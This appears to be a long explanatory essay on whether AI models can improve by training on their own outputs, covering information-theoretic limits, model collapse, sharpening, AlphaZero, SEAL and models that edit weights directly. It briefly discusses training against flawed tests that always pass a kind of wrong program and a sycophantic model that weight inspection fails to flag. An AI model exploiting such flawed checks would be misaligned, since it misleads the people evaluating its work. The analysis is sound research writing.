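
Suppose a poet was born in one of 16 towns, all equally likely, and a model's training data narrowed the choice to four. The model has two of the four bits needed to identify the town. If it writes a thousand essays about the poet's childhood and trains on them, its successor will still have at most two bits, and any method it uses to guess the town will be right no more than a quarter of the time.

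Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to self-training. Let X be the truth about a task and Z the weights after some round. The model with weights Z writes a dataset D, and training on D produces new weights Z′. The chain rule for information gives two ways of writing what D and Z′ jointly reveal about X:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z′|D) = I(X;Z′) + I(X;D|Z′)

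The second term on the left is zero, because the new weights add no information about X once D is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative. So I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;D), and by the same reasoning I(X;D) ≤ I(X;Z). The new weights therefore hold no more information about the task than the old ones.

The proof assumes that the loop is closed, meaning that nothing else that depends on X gets in. New documents or test results would break that assumption, as would a researcher who runs the loop ten times and keeps the run with the best benchmark score. Random sampling would not break it, because although it makes the outputs more varied, the random numbers are unrelated to the poet's birthplace.

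Li and colleagues show that an external signal S raises the limit to I(X;Z) + I(X;S|Z). The added term is the information the signal provides beyond what the model already contains. If an archivist says that the poet was born in the north, where two of the four remaining towns are, the signal adds one bit. Repeating the statement adds nothing. Similarly, a fixed set of reference answers adds less as the model absorbs it, until it has nothing left to add.

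Li and colleagues count a frozen judge model as an external signal because it does not change along with the model it judges. That is right if the judge has information the model lacks. But a frozen copy of the starting model can only restore information lost in later rounds, not add to what the model started with. A judge that keeps changing may not even restore what was lost. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained one on its own earlier verdicts and had it judge the same outputs each time. Its acceptance rate fell with every iteration until it rejected nearly everything, although each of its critiques looked plausible.

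### Model collapse

The inequality allows a closed loop to keep all its information forever, but in practice each generation trains on a finite sample of the previous one's outputs, which may miss rare kinds of output. If one output in 1,000 is of some rare kind, a sample of 1,000 contains none of that kind 37% of the time. Once a generation has lost it, imitation cannot bring it back. Zenil and colleagues calculate the average loss for a model that reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls by an average of 1/N each round, where N is the sample size. At 1,000 samples per round, diversity halves about every 690 rounds, and eventually only one distinct output is left.

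In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this kind of degeneration model collapse. Early on, models lose the rare parts of the original distribution. Later, their outputs become narrow and bear little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is sampling error. Errors may also arise because the network can't represent the distribution or the training procedure fits it badly, and all these errors can build up over generations.

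They tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The model wrote a continuation for each passage of encyclopedia text, and the next generation of the model trained on those continuations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is effectively choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. Later generations that trained only on model-written text did worse, although they still learned some of the task. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model kept writing about architecture, but the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

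Those experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they replaced most or all of the real data with the model's own outputs, which nobody trying to improve a model would choose to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original data and add each new synthetic batch to it. If every batch is as large as the original dataset, the real share of the data falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, but the real data still prevents collapse. However, a model trained this way may never improve either.

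*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, a later paper by the independent researcher Jingwei Chen (2025), treats all such remedies as ways of adding entropy. A sample of m outputs contains at most m different ones, so its entropy is at most log₂ m, or 10 bits for 1,024 outputs. If each model closely fits the previous model's sample, its entropy will be at most about that high. Mixing in a share λ of some varied source, which Chen calls an entropy reservoir, guarantees entropy of at least λ times the source's entropy, less an allowance for training error. For a 10% share of a source with 20 bits of entropy, the guaranteed minimum is at most 2 bits, so the guarantee is weak.

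The reservoir can be real data, a teacher model, web search or human feedback. It can also be uniform random noise, which would keep a model's answers varied without making them truer. Entropy is therefore a better explanation of why loops collapse than of why some improve. In Chen's experiments with distilgpt2, another small language model, random sampling without real data preserved some variety, but perplexity rose sharply. Mixing in 10% real data kept both under control. In another experiment, an image generator trained for 60 generations on its own handwritten digits. The digits became indistinguishable blurs while training losses stayed low. Only a separate, frozen classifier revealed the failure, so if a self-training system monitored only its own losses, its collapse could go undetected.

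### Sharpening

Li and colleagues conclude from the inequality that closed loops degrade in practice. But a model can lose information and still score better. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question, 56, 60% of the time, and then learns to give it every time. Its accuracy on that question rises from 60% to 100%, even though no new fact has entered the loop and its answers no longer show how unsure it used to be.

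Language models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one. A model can therefore generate many answers, score them itself and train on the best, so that it more reliably gives answers it already scores highly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call this sharpening and build a theory of self-training on it in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In the simplest version, the score is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

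A model may need training to give its own most probable answer because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it starts an answer with word A 60% of the time and with word B 40% of the time. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 30%. After B, there is only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, starts with A and misses the most probable answer. Finding that answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no fast general method is known, but computing the probability of an answer that is already written is easy.

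One form of sharpening in effect raises every answer's probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to 1. Cubing the probabilities in this example lifts the B answer from 40% to 54%. More than half of answers now start with B, so greedy decoding finds the most likely answer. Huang and colleagues prove that this always happens when an answer's probability exceeds one half. Self-training of this kind moves the search from answering to training, so the model searches once and stores the result in its weights.

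The amount of searching needed depends on how often the model already produces the answer it rates highest. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient as the average of 1/p over all problems, where p is the probability that the model produces that answer. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample answers and look up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. If p is 1% on every problem, the coefficient is 100. If p is 50% on half the problems and 0.1% on the others, it is 501, almost entirely because of the harder half. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement in some cases, but only when the model has a suitable mathematical structure.

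To test the theory, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each problem, kept the one with the highest probability and fine-tuned on the kept answers. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose by 19% relative to the original model's greedy answers. On GSM8K, a set of elementary school problems, it rose by only 2%. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint (saved version) in each training run. The researchers also found that, with 50 attempts, the models they tested almost always produced at least one correct answer. This is weaker evidence of hidden ability than it sounds, because several of the tests were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 random guesses would nearly always include a correct one.

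Sharpening helps only where the model's most probable answers tend to be right. It would make the toy model that favours 54 less accurate, because squaring the probabilities raises that wrong answer's probability from 73% to 88%. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy fall in some experiments as they chose from more samples. In some of these cases, the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a good guide. In others, the most probable answers were short and left out the reasoning needed to solve the problem.

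The theory also predicts that the gains will fade. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so a second round pushes the model towards the same top answers as the first. Once those answers have nearly all the probability, there is nothing left to sharpen. This fits the common pattern in which self-training helps for a few rounds and then stalls. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, accuracy peaked in round four of a 15-round run. In the terms of the growth models, g is below 1. But the prediction assumes that the model's standard for judging answers stays fixed. If training also made the model a better judge, its ranking of answers could change and allow new gains, which the mathematics of sharpening does not cover.

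### Information and the ability to use it

Sharpening exploits the fact that the data processing inequality ignores the computation needed to extract information. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a row of n cells, one of which contains a 1 while the rest contain zeros. The row fully determines the position of the 1, which amounts to 10 bits of information when there are 1,024 cells. A reader who has time to inspect only half the cells learns 5.5 bits on average, while one who inspects them all learns 10. The extra computation makes more of the row's information usable without adding any to the row.

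For many subjects, the data processing inequality hardly applies. Mutual information measures uncertainty about random quantities, and 7 × 8 is not random. An observer who knew the rules of arithmetic and had unlimited computing power would already know every product, and so would learn nothing from data about products. A real model has limited computing power, so it can know the rules and still get the answer wrong.

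A model that trains only on its own outputs can generate correct training examples for a skill it lacks. For instance, multiplying two prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. A model that can multiply could compute 61 × 89 = 5,429, then reverse the example so that 5,429 is the question and the two primes are the answer. It could generate any number of these examples and train on them to get better at factoring, without any outside data. This would work badly for a model that multiplied badly, because its training examples would contain its errors.

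Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, used real chess games to test how the order of data affects what a model learns. They trained one model on the moves followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. Both versions contain the same information, but the first model can work out the position by following the moves, while the second has to infer how the position came about. The second model's data was harder to predict, and the model learned more from it. After fine-tuning on new tasks, the two models did equally well on chess puzzles, but the second was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

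They propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level, so data scores highly if a model keeps getting better at predicting it for a long time. To show that computation can create such structure, they used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A language model saw random starting rows and had to predict each row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the model soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, the result looked random and the model made no progress. Under rule 54, the model improved slowly throughout as it picked up recurring patterns. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to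 run.

Computation alone therefore does not ensure that a model's self-written training data contains structure it can learn, because some computations produce only trivial output or noise. Epiplexity also measures only how much structure a model absorbs, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. And some consequences of known rules take too much computing power to learn. When Finzi and colleagues hid part of the starting row under rule 30, the model could learn to work through the possibilities, but the computing power required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

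### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the clearest demonstration that a system can learn from its own outputs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without seeing any human games, starting with the rules of each game and a network with random weights.

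AlphaZero's network takes a game position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, a search program plays out many possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly and that have led to good positions. The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, which is scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The next games use the improved network, which improves the search too.

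In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. That figure somewhat understates the amount of training, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games in parallel. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better moves to examine. It had also rediscovered the 12 most common human openings.

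The theories explain this success differently. For Li and colleagues and for Zenil and colleagues, self-play is not a closed loop, because the rules determine the result of every game independently of the network's estimates. Finzi and colleagues stress that the rules are a very short program, while the trained network holds megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. On their account, computation created that knowledge. Both explanations seem right, but they cover different parts of the success. The rules provided a way to correct the network's errors. If its own estimate had decided who won, it could have become ever more confident in a mistaken idea of good chess. But the rules supplied little information, since a win, draw or loss carries at most 1.6 bits per game and anyone with a list of the moves could work it out. The rest of the improvement came from the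 search and from training on millions of positions.

AlphaZero is also a rare case in which getting better at a task automatically improves training. A stronger player generates stronger games to learn from, which is the third premise of the argument for runaway improvement. But people designed the search and the learning algorithm, and neither changed during training. Chess also has an exact score that takes almost no computation and never needs revising. Zenil and colleagues point out that a broader kind of self-improvement would also have to improve the standards used to evaluate it, and that the more of those standards the system supplies, the greater the risk that it counts agreement with itself as progress.

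### What escapes the theorems

Training a model on its own outputs is no longer a closed loop once any external signal enters, even if no human takes part and the model writes all the training data. The possible sources of correction differ in what they can add.

| Source of correction | What it can add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | The result of each game | Anything outside the game |
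| Proof checker | Whether a proof follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem is worth proving, or means what its author intended |
| Program tests | Whether code works in the tested cases, and how fast | What the code does in other cases |
| Experiments and measurements | Facts about the world that the model has never met | Which experiment to run, and how to interpret it |
| Frozen judge model | Whatever the judge knows and the model does not | Errors the judge makes consistently |
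| The model's current opinion | Nothing from outside | Whether the opinion is right |

A source does not have to be perfect. Li and colleagues note that random errors in a signal tend to cancel out over many updates, whereas consistent errors add up. A test suite that randomly fails some correct programs is therefore less harmful than one that always passes a particular kind of wrong program, which training will teach the model to write.

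Nobody knows how much outside signal a self-improving model needs, and Chen and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. The calculation with α gives an answer only for a model that copies a fixed source. It doesn't cover a model trained with a proof checker, because the checker's verdicts do not correspond to any share of the training data. Schaul, whose position paper Chen and colleagues discuss, gives conditions but no amount. An agent in a closed system could master any skill if its feedback were informative enough and matched the real goal, its experience were broad enough, and it had the capacity to learn. "Closed" has a looser meaning here than in the data processing argument, because the system can contain its own source of correct feedback, as a chess program contains the rules.

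The theorems therefore limit the information available to a model in a closed loop, but they don't set a general ceiling on capability. Self-training can't reveal the poet's birthplace, or the outcome of a drug trial that nobody has run, unless the answer follows from something the model already contains. In mathematics, programming and games, the right answers follow from known rules, so the limits are computing power and the reliability of whatever checks the answers.

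AI research falls largely on the second side of this line. To check whether a change to a model's weights makes it better at programming, a computer can run the changed model on new programming problems and test its code. A model that edits its own weights can therefore get an external signal without waiting for a laboratory or a human expert. But the signal is only as good as the tests, and each trial uses some of the computing power that Ho and Whitfill expect to run short.

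## Experiments in which a model writes its own training data

In SEAL, a model learns to turn new passages into self-edits, which are training data for updating its own weights. The external signal comes from passages it has not seen and questions about them with known answers. Zweiger and colleagues' model got clearly better at writing self-edits over two rounds of training. But when other researchers later applied a hundred such updates in a row, the model ended up knowing less than when it started.

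### SEAL's two loops

SEAL prompts a model to list implications of a passage. Given a passage about a bridge that opened in 1932 after eight years of construction, the model might write "Construction of the bridge began in 1924." These notes are called the self-edit. SEAL then fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the notes, using a low-rank adapter, and tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. This inner loop changes the weights from θ to θ′, and the change in accuracy shows whether the update helped.

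The outer loop trains the model to write better notes. In each round, the model writes five sets of notes for each of 50 passages. The program tests every set in three fine-tuning runs and averages the scores, because a passage has only about five questions and one lucky answer can move a score by 20 points. It keeps the best set for each passage and discards all the fine-tuned copies. Then it fine-tunes the model on the 50 best sets, each paired with the prompt that produced it, and the next round begins.

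In the general version of the method, the reward r is 1 if a self-edit improves the model's score and 0 otherwise. In the experiment with passages, only the best of the five sets gets a reward of 1. Training increases the average of r × ln p, where p is the probability that the model writes the self-edit when given the passage. Self-edits with r = 0 add nothing to this average, so the method amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the successful ones, as in STaR.

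This calculation treats r as fixed, although r depends on the current weights. Notes that help this round's model may be useless to the next one, so SEAL has to write and test new notes in every round. Zweiger and colleagues first tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO. GRPO compares each output's reward with the average for other outputs from the same prompt, and PPO limits how much a single update can change the model's behaviour. Training was unstable with both, so they switched to the simpler filtered fine-tuning.

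### Learning facts from a passage

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about seven billion weights. The passages came from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions and answers. For the final test, Zweiger and colleagues used 200 passages left out of training, with 974 questions. The model wrote its notes without seeing the questions. In one version of the test, the researchers updated the model on each passage separately, starting from the same weights each time. In the other, they made a single update using five sets of notes for each of the 200 passages.

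| Training text | Correct answers, one passage per update | Correct answers, 200 passages in one update |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely improved the model's answers to questions. Training on the model's own notes helped, even though everything in them came from the passage or from what the model already knew. This fits the distinction between having information and being able to use it, since the notes state facts in forms that are easier to learn from.

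SEAL's training then raised accuracy from 39.7% to 47.0%. Notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, gave about the same accuracy, with a difference of 0.7 points, or about seven questions. In the 200-passage test, even the untrained model's notes were more useful than GPT-4.1's, so the single-passage result is weak evidence about which model writes better training data in general.

A better prompt could achieve more than two rounds of training. Zweiger and colleagues tried five prompts:

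| Prompt | Before training | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| Rewrite as questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% |

Adding the word "long" to the original prompt raised accuracy by 9.6 points, while training raised it by 7.3. With the original prompt, SEAL may therefore have partly learned to write more. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because training raised accuracy with every prompt, by 2.5 to 11.4 points. But for the three prompts that worked best, nearly all of the gain came in the first round of training. With the original prompt, rounds after the second added little.

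### Choosing settings for puzzles

In a second experiment, the self-edit was a choice of training settings. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, worked on puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For each puzzle, the model decided whether to use each of four ways of generating extra examples, such as rotating or resizing the grids. It also chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether the loss covered the whole text or only the answer.

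Zweiger and colleagues ran one round of training on 11 puzzles. The model generated 15 self-edits for each puzzle, and the researchers reinforced the settings that led to a correct solution. They then tested five self-edits on each of eight other puzzles. The model solved none of these puzzles without an update. Settings from the untrained model led to a correct solution 20% of the time, compared with 72.5% for settings from the trained model and 100% for settings chosen by human researchers.

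These percentages describe only 40 attempts, so 72.5% means 29 successes and 20% means eight. The researchers had also selected the eight puzzles because the model could solve them with good settings, which is why the human settings scored 100%. The results are therefore little evidence of how the method would perform on ARC as a whole. The model clearly learned to choose better settings, but since one human configuration solved all eight puzzles, it may have learned a single good configuration and repeated it instead of learning to fit the settings to each puzzle.

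### What the model controls

In the experiment with passages, the model controlled only the wording of the notes. Zweiger and colleagues chose the prompt and set the learning rate, the adapter size and the number of passes after trying many combinations. In the puzzle experiment, the model chose the settings from a fixed list. People decided everything else in both experiments, including the correct answers and the number of rounds.

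Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher model could write the self-edits for a student model and be rewarded for the student's progress. The results with GPT-4.1's notes already show that one model can learn from notes written by another.

The two loops also do not build on each other. The inner loop teaches a copy of the model about a bridge, and the program then deletes that copy. Only the outer loop, a fixed procedure designed by people, changes the model that writes the next notes. Even if the program kept the copy, knowing when construction of a bridge began would not help it write better notes about other subjects. The argument for runaway improvement requires a model that gets better at improving itself, but SEAL's self-edits only make the model better at a task.

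The outer loop seems to produce an improver gain, since later versions of the model write more useful notes. But the experiment is not a clean swap test, because after each round the model that wrote the notes was also the one that learned from them, and training might have made it a better learner as well as a better writer. Taken at face value, the results show gains shrinking rather than compounding. Accuracy with the original prompt rose by 4.0 points in the first round, 3.3 in the second, and less after that.

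Testing self-edits also takes a lot of computation. Each test takes 30 to 45 seconds because it involves fine-tuning a model and then questioning it, whereas checking a mathematical answer can be as simple as comparing two strings. A round of 750 tests (50 passages, five sets of notes per passage and three runs per set) took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips. The passages were short, and the model was far smaller than the leading ones.

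SEAL cannot train on ordinary documents because it needs supplied test questions. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. Errors in those questions would affect the reward, but the questions could at least be checked against the passage, which comes from outside the model.

### Attempts to reproduce and beat SEAL

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* repeated parts of SEAL's experiment with passages, using the newer Qwen3-8B. With the prompt to list implications, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 27.4% over four rounds. With the prompt to rewrite the passage, it fell from 50.3% to 40.7%, whereas SEAL's own results had improved. The uncertainty on each figure is about 3 points, so the decline is probably real.

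Several differences from SEAL could explain the result. The researchers trained on the notes without the original passage, to measure what the notes contributed. Qwen3-8B had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, unlike the model in SEAL, and they reused training settings that suited the older model. They also kept two sets of notes per passage instead of one and used a different model to grade the answers. The result shows that the method can make a model worse when the conditions change, but given these differences, it does not refute SEAL.

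The same researchers also let the model write the prompt for its notes and choose the training settings. In one version, the model could see the two best and two worst prompts so far, starting with prompts written by people. Its first attempt in the final test used too high a learning rate and scored 4.4%. Two rounds later it reached 45.1%, still below the 50.3% for the best human prompt before any training, and then it fell to 36.5%. By the end, the five prompts it proposed in each round were almost identical, a loss of variety like the one in model collapse. The most successful prompt combined paraphrases with a list of implications, much like the human examples the model had seen.

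SEAL also has less of an advantage when there is plenty of training text. *SPA* (2026) compared it with a simpler method of generating synthetic text about SQuAD passages. SEAL did better with small amounts of text, but the simpler method overtook it at about 27 samples per passage. At 120 million tokens (words or pieces of words), SEAL reached 74.2% and the simpler method reached 91.3%, which is about the score of a model that could read the passage while answering. One possible reason is that rewarding the best notes for each passage makes them more alike, so additional notes add little.

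Storing a document in a model's weights may not require fine-tuning. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes a system that generates an adapter for a document in less than a second. On SQuAD, a model with that adapter reached 82.5% of the accuracy it had with the passage in its prompt. Generating adapters this way removes most of the delay in SEAL's inner loop, but it doesn't make the model better at finding improvements.

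### Forgetting over successive edits

SEAL's main experiment updated the model on each passage separately, starting from the same weights each time. A model that kept improving itself would have to make each update on top of the last. Zweiger and colleagues tried this with a short series of passages, testing the model on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, although the model did not break down completely. The reward depended only on the current passage, so the training did not discourage forgetting.

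The damage was much worse in a longer series. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied SEAL's procedure to 100 passages in a row. At the end, the model correctly answered only 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages. The same model without any updates scored 28.2%, so the updated model had lost even what it knew before it read the passages. It had also become worse at learning. Its accuracy on a passage immediately after the update averaged only 13.7% over the series.

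Their own method lets the model choose where to store new knowledge. For each passage, the model names up to ten of its 28 layers (the successive stages of its calculations), and a program trains adapters only in those. A frozen model that had already gone through SEAL training writes the notes. The reward is the accuracy on the current passage, minus λ times the average drop in accuracy on earlier passages since the model first learned them. Suppose one choice of layers gives 60% on the current passage but lowers accuracy on earlier ones by an average of 25 points, while another gives 50% and lowers it by 5. With λ = 0, the first choice earns the higher reward, 60 against 50, but with λ = 1 the second does, 45 against 35.

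| Method | Accuracy straight after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure in sequence | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Model chooses layers, λ = 0 | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Model chooses layers, λ = 1 | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

The penalty reduced forgetting considerably without making the model worse at learning new passages. But even the best method left the model 7.7 points worse than it would have been without any updates. The fixed rule of updating the last ten layers preserved earlier knowledge almost as well as the model's own choices, which mainly helped it learn the current passage. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that rejects or scales down any edit that would cause too much forgetting.

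Wang and colleagues also tested a reward that needs no questions. The reward is higher for updates that make the current text more probable to the model without making earlier texts less probable. They split long documents into segments, updated the model on each segment in turn, and then asked it a question about the whole document without showing it the text. On 40 documents of up to 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 42.3%, compared with 32.5% for the original model without the document and 38.0% with it. On 20 documents about twice as long, accuracy was 37.0%, compared with 23.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on one segment after another, which was worse than no training. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a model could learn to store unlabelled text without people writing questions about it.

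### Making room for new knowledge

Another way to avoid overwriting old knowledge is to add weights. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, built a network whose blocks update at different rates. Before an update overwrites a fast block, a consolidation step adds a small adapter to a slower block. This step trains only the adapter, until the network with the updated fast block behaves like the network before the update. The slower block's older weights stay frozen, so the new knowledge cannot overwrite them.

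The second step, called dreaming, is a modified version of SEAL. The model writes synthetic data, and a filter keeps the items that would affect the weights most, along with a few random ones. A program then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each item and rewards the items that improve that copy's score on a supplied task. To make the data more varied, the model also uses randomly chosen groups of its weights as it writes.

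With one SQuAD passage per update, the full system scored 48.9%, against 46.7% for SEAL in the same study. With 200 passages, it scored 46.2%, against 43.2% for SEAL. Without dreaming, the part based on SEAL, the system's scores fell to 35.7% and 36.2% respectively, so most of the benefit came from that part. On the ARC puzzles, the system succeeded in 80% of attempts, against 72.5% for SEAL, a difference of three attempts out of 40.

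To test forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues taught a model to translate from two languages it did not know, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With three stages of consolidation, it did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. But they tested consolidation without dreaming, so the result does not show whether the model would keep its earlier knowledge through many rounds of training on data it wrote itself.

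*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add new knowledge to a model without changing its rounded weights. To save memory, developers often release models with each weight rounded to one of 16 values. If two neighbouring values are 0.3 and 0.4, any weight between 0.3 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. Training can therefore move a weight within its rounding interval and store the difference in a separate file. Rounding the updated weights again gives back exactly the released model, and deleting the extra file undoes the update. The researchers chose the facts, and an ordinary training program added them to the model. Although the subtitle describes models that update their own weights, the paper discusses self-directed updates only as a future possibility.

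The experiments still provide some of the most detailed measurements of the effects of repeated updates. After five later updates, a model retained only 19.3% of what it had learned in the first. When each update also included a sample of the earlier material, a method called rehearsal, it retained 84.8%. In a series of six updates to a model with eight billion weights, rehearsal and periodic re-rounding kept performance on every earlier task at 92.8% or more of its original level. But the model was losing its ability to learn, as recall of newly taught facts fell from 76% for the first task to 38% for the last in one run, and from 82% to 45% in another.

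The updates also harmed unrelated abilities. Over a cycle of six tasks, accuracy fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three general benchmarks and by 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion. More than half of the HellaSwag loss came with the first task. In a self-improving system, losses like these could weaken the next update even if the model remembered every fact it had stored. Liu and colleagues also estimated that, without re-rounding, a smaller model could learn in total only about 2.3 to 3.4 times what it learned from its first task.

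### Learning more from the same documents

SEAL needs a new passage for each update. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Yang (2026) asks whether a model can also learn more from documents it already has. According to the thesis, a continually self-improving system must keep storing new knowledge in its weights without catastrophic forgetting, generate training data that improves it beyond what existing human data allows, and choose its own learning algorithm. SEAL does not fully meet any of these conditions because it forgets, its reward depends on human questions, and it chooses at most a few settings.

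In one set of experiments, Yang used GPT-4 to expand a small collection of documents into a much larger synthetic one by generating text about the people, places and ideas in it and how they relate. Training on this text taught a smaller model the content of the documents, and mixing in some of that model's original training data limited forgetting. But the smaller model may have learned partly from GPT-4's own knowledge.

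A second set of experiments ruled out that explanation by using no outside teacher. The method pairs similar documents from a fixed collection and trains a model to write one document of each pair when given the other. The model then writes new documents based on the real ones, such as a programming tutorial based on a research paper, and another model trains from scratch on the real and synthetic documents together. Yang compared this model with a second one trained repeatedly on the real documents alone, using the same amount of computing power, and with a third that had 20 times as many different real documents. In question answering, the synthetic documents provided about 43% of the third model's advantage over the second when the models had three billion weights, and 58% when they had six billion.

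No new facts entered the process, so the gain must have come from making relationships between the documents easier to learn. The result is therefore stronger evidence of self-improvement than SEAL's. It also concerns the main training run, which affects far more of a model's abilities than a small adapter does but is the slowest part of developing a model. The figures cover one step, from a fixed collection of documents to a better model, and do not show whether that model could write still better documents for its successor.

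## Experiments in which a model rewrites its weights without training

SEAL uses gradient descent to put its notes into the weights, so testing each self-edit requires a training run. In November 2026, two groups of researchers skipped training and had models rewrite weights directly. One group had a leading model edit a much smaller one, and the other had a model edit itself.

Many of the edits replaced a matrix W with W − αuuᵀW, which subtracts α times the part of W's output that points along the direction u. With u = (1, 0) and α = 0.05, an output of (10, 4) becomes (9.5, 4). With α = 1 it becomes (0, 4), and with α = 6 it becomes (−50, 4), which reverses the part along u and makes it five times as large. If the signals shift along u whenever the model makes a certain kind of mistake, the edit should make that mistake less likely.

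### A leading model edits a smaller one

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights. According to its documentation, this small model often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. Astra could run the model up to 50 times on batches of practice problems or on texts of its choice. The edit raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

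*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes Astra's method from the released logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with some productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran the small model on all eight and took the difference between the average signals for the two kinds of text as u. Applying the edit to two layers with α = 1 raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, whereas a random direction gave only 12.5%. The final edit used α = 6 on the 64 columns in each layer that pushed hardest towards looping, a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

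Astra spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the value of α. Barry replaced that search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers under linear constraints. The program found the smallest change that would push looping text away from u while hardly affecting productive reasoning. It took about a minute per run and matched Astra's accuracy while changing an eighth as many weights. Even with a direction found by a simple repetition detector, accuracy on MATH-500 reached 47.8%, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. However, Barry used the two layers that Astra had picked.

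ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, shows that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, a known technique in which researchers shift a network's signals in a fixed direction as it runs. The prompt had also mentioned looping as a possible issue. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a capable human researcher could have done all of this. These points count against the claim that Astra's skill exceeds what humans or conventional algorithms can do. They matter less for the argument about runaway improvement, which requires only that AI can do part of the work.

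A more serious limit is that the edit removed an obstacle without adding any mathematical ability. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, accuracy rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The result may also have depended on luck. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once for each budget, and that the attempt with 25 runs of the small model reached only 14.1% on MATH-500.

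In other experiments, Astra worked from the raw weights without tools. It named the game that each of four small networks had learned to play, and it repaired a driving network that had failed all 256 of its attempts. But Honnibal (2026) notes in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that these networks had at most 172,000 weights. Astra used Python in every experiment on a language model. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic.

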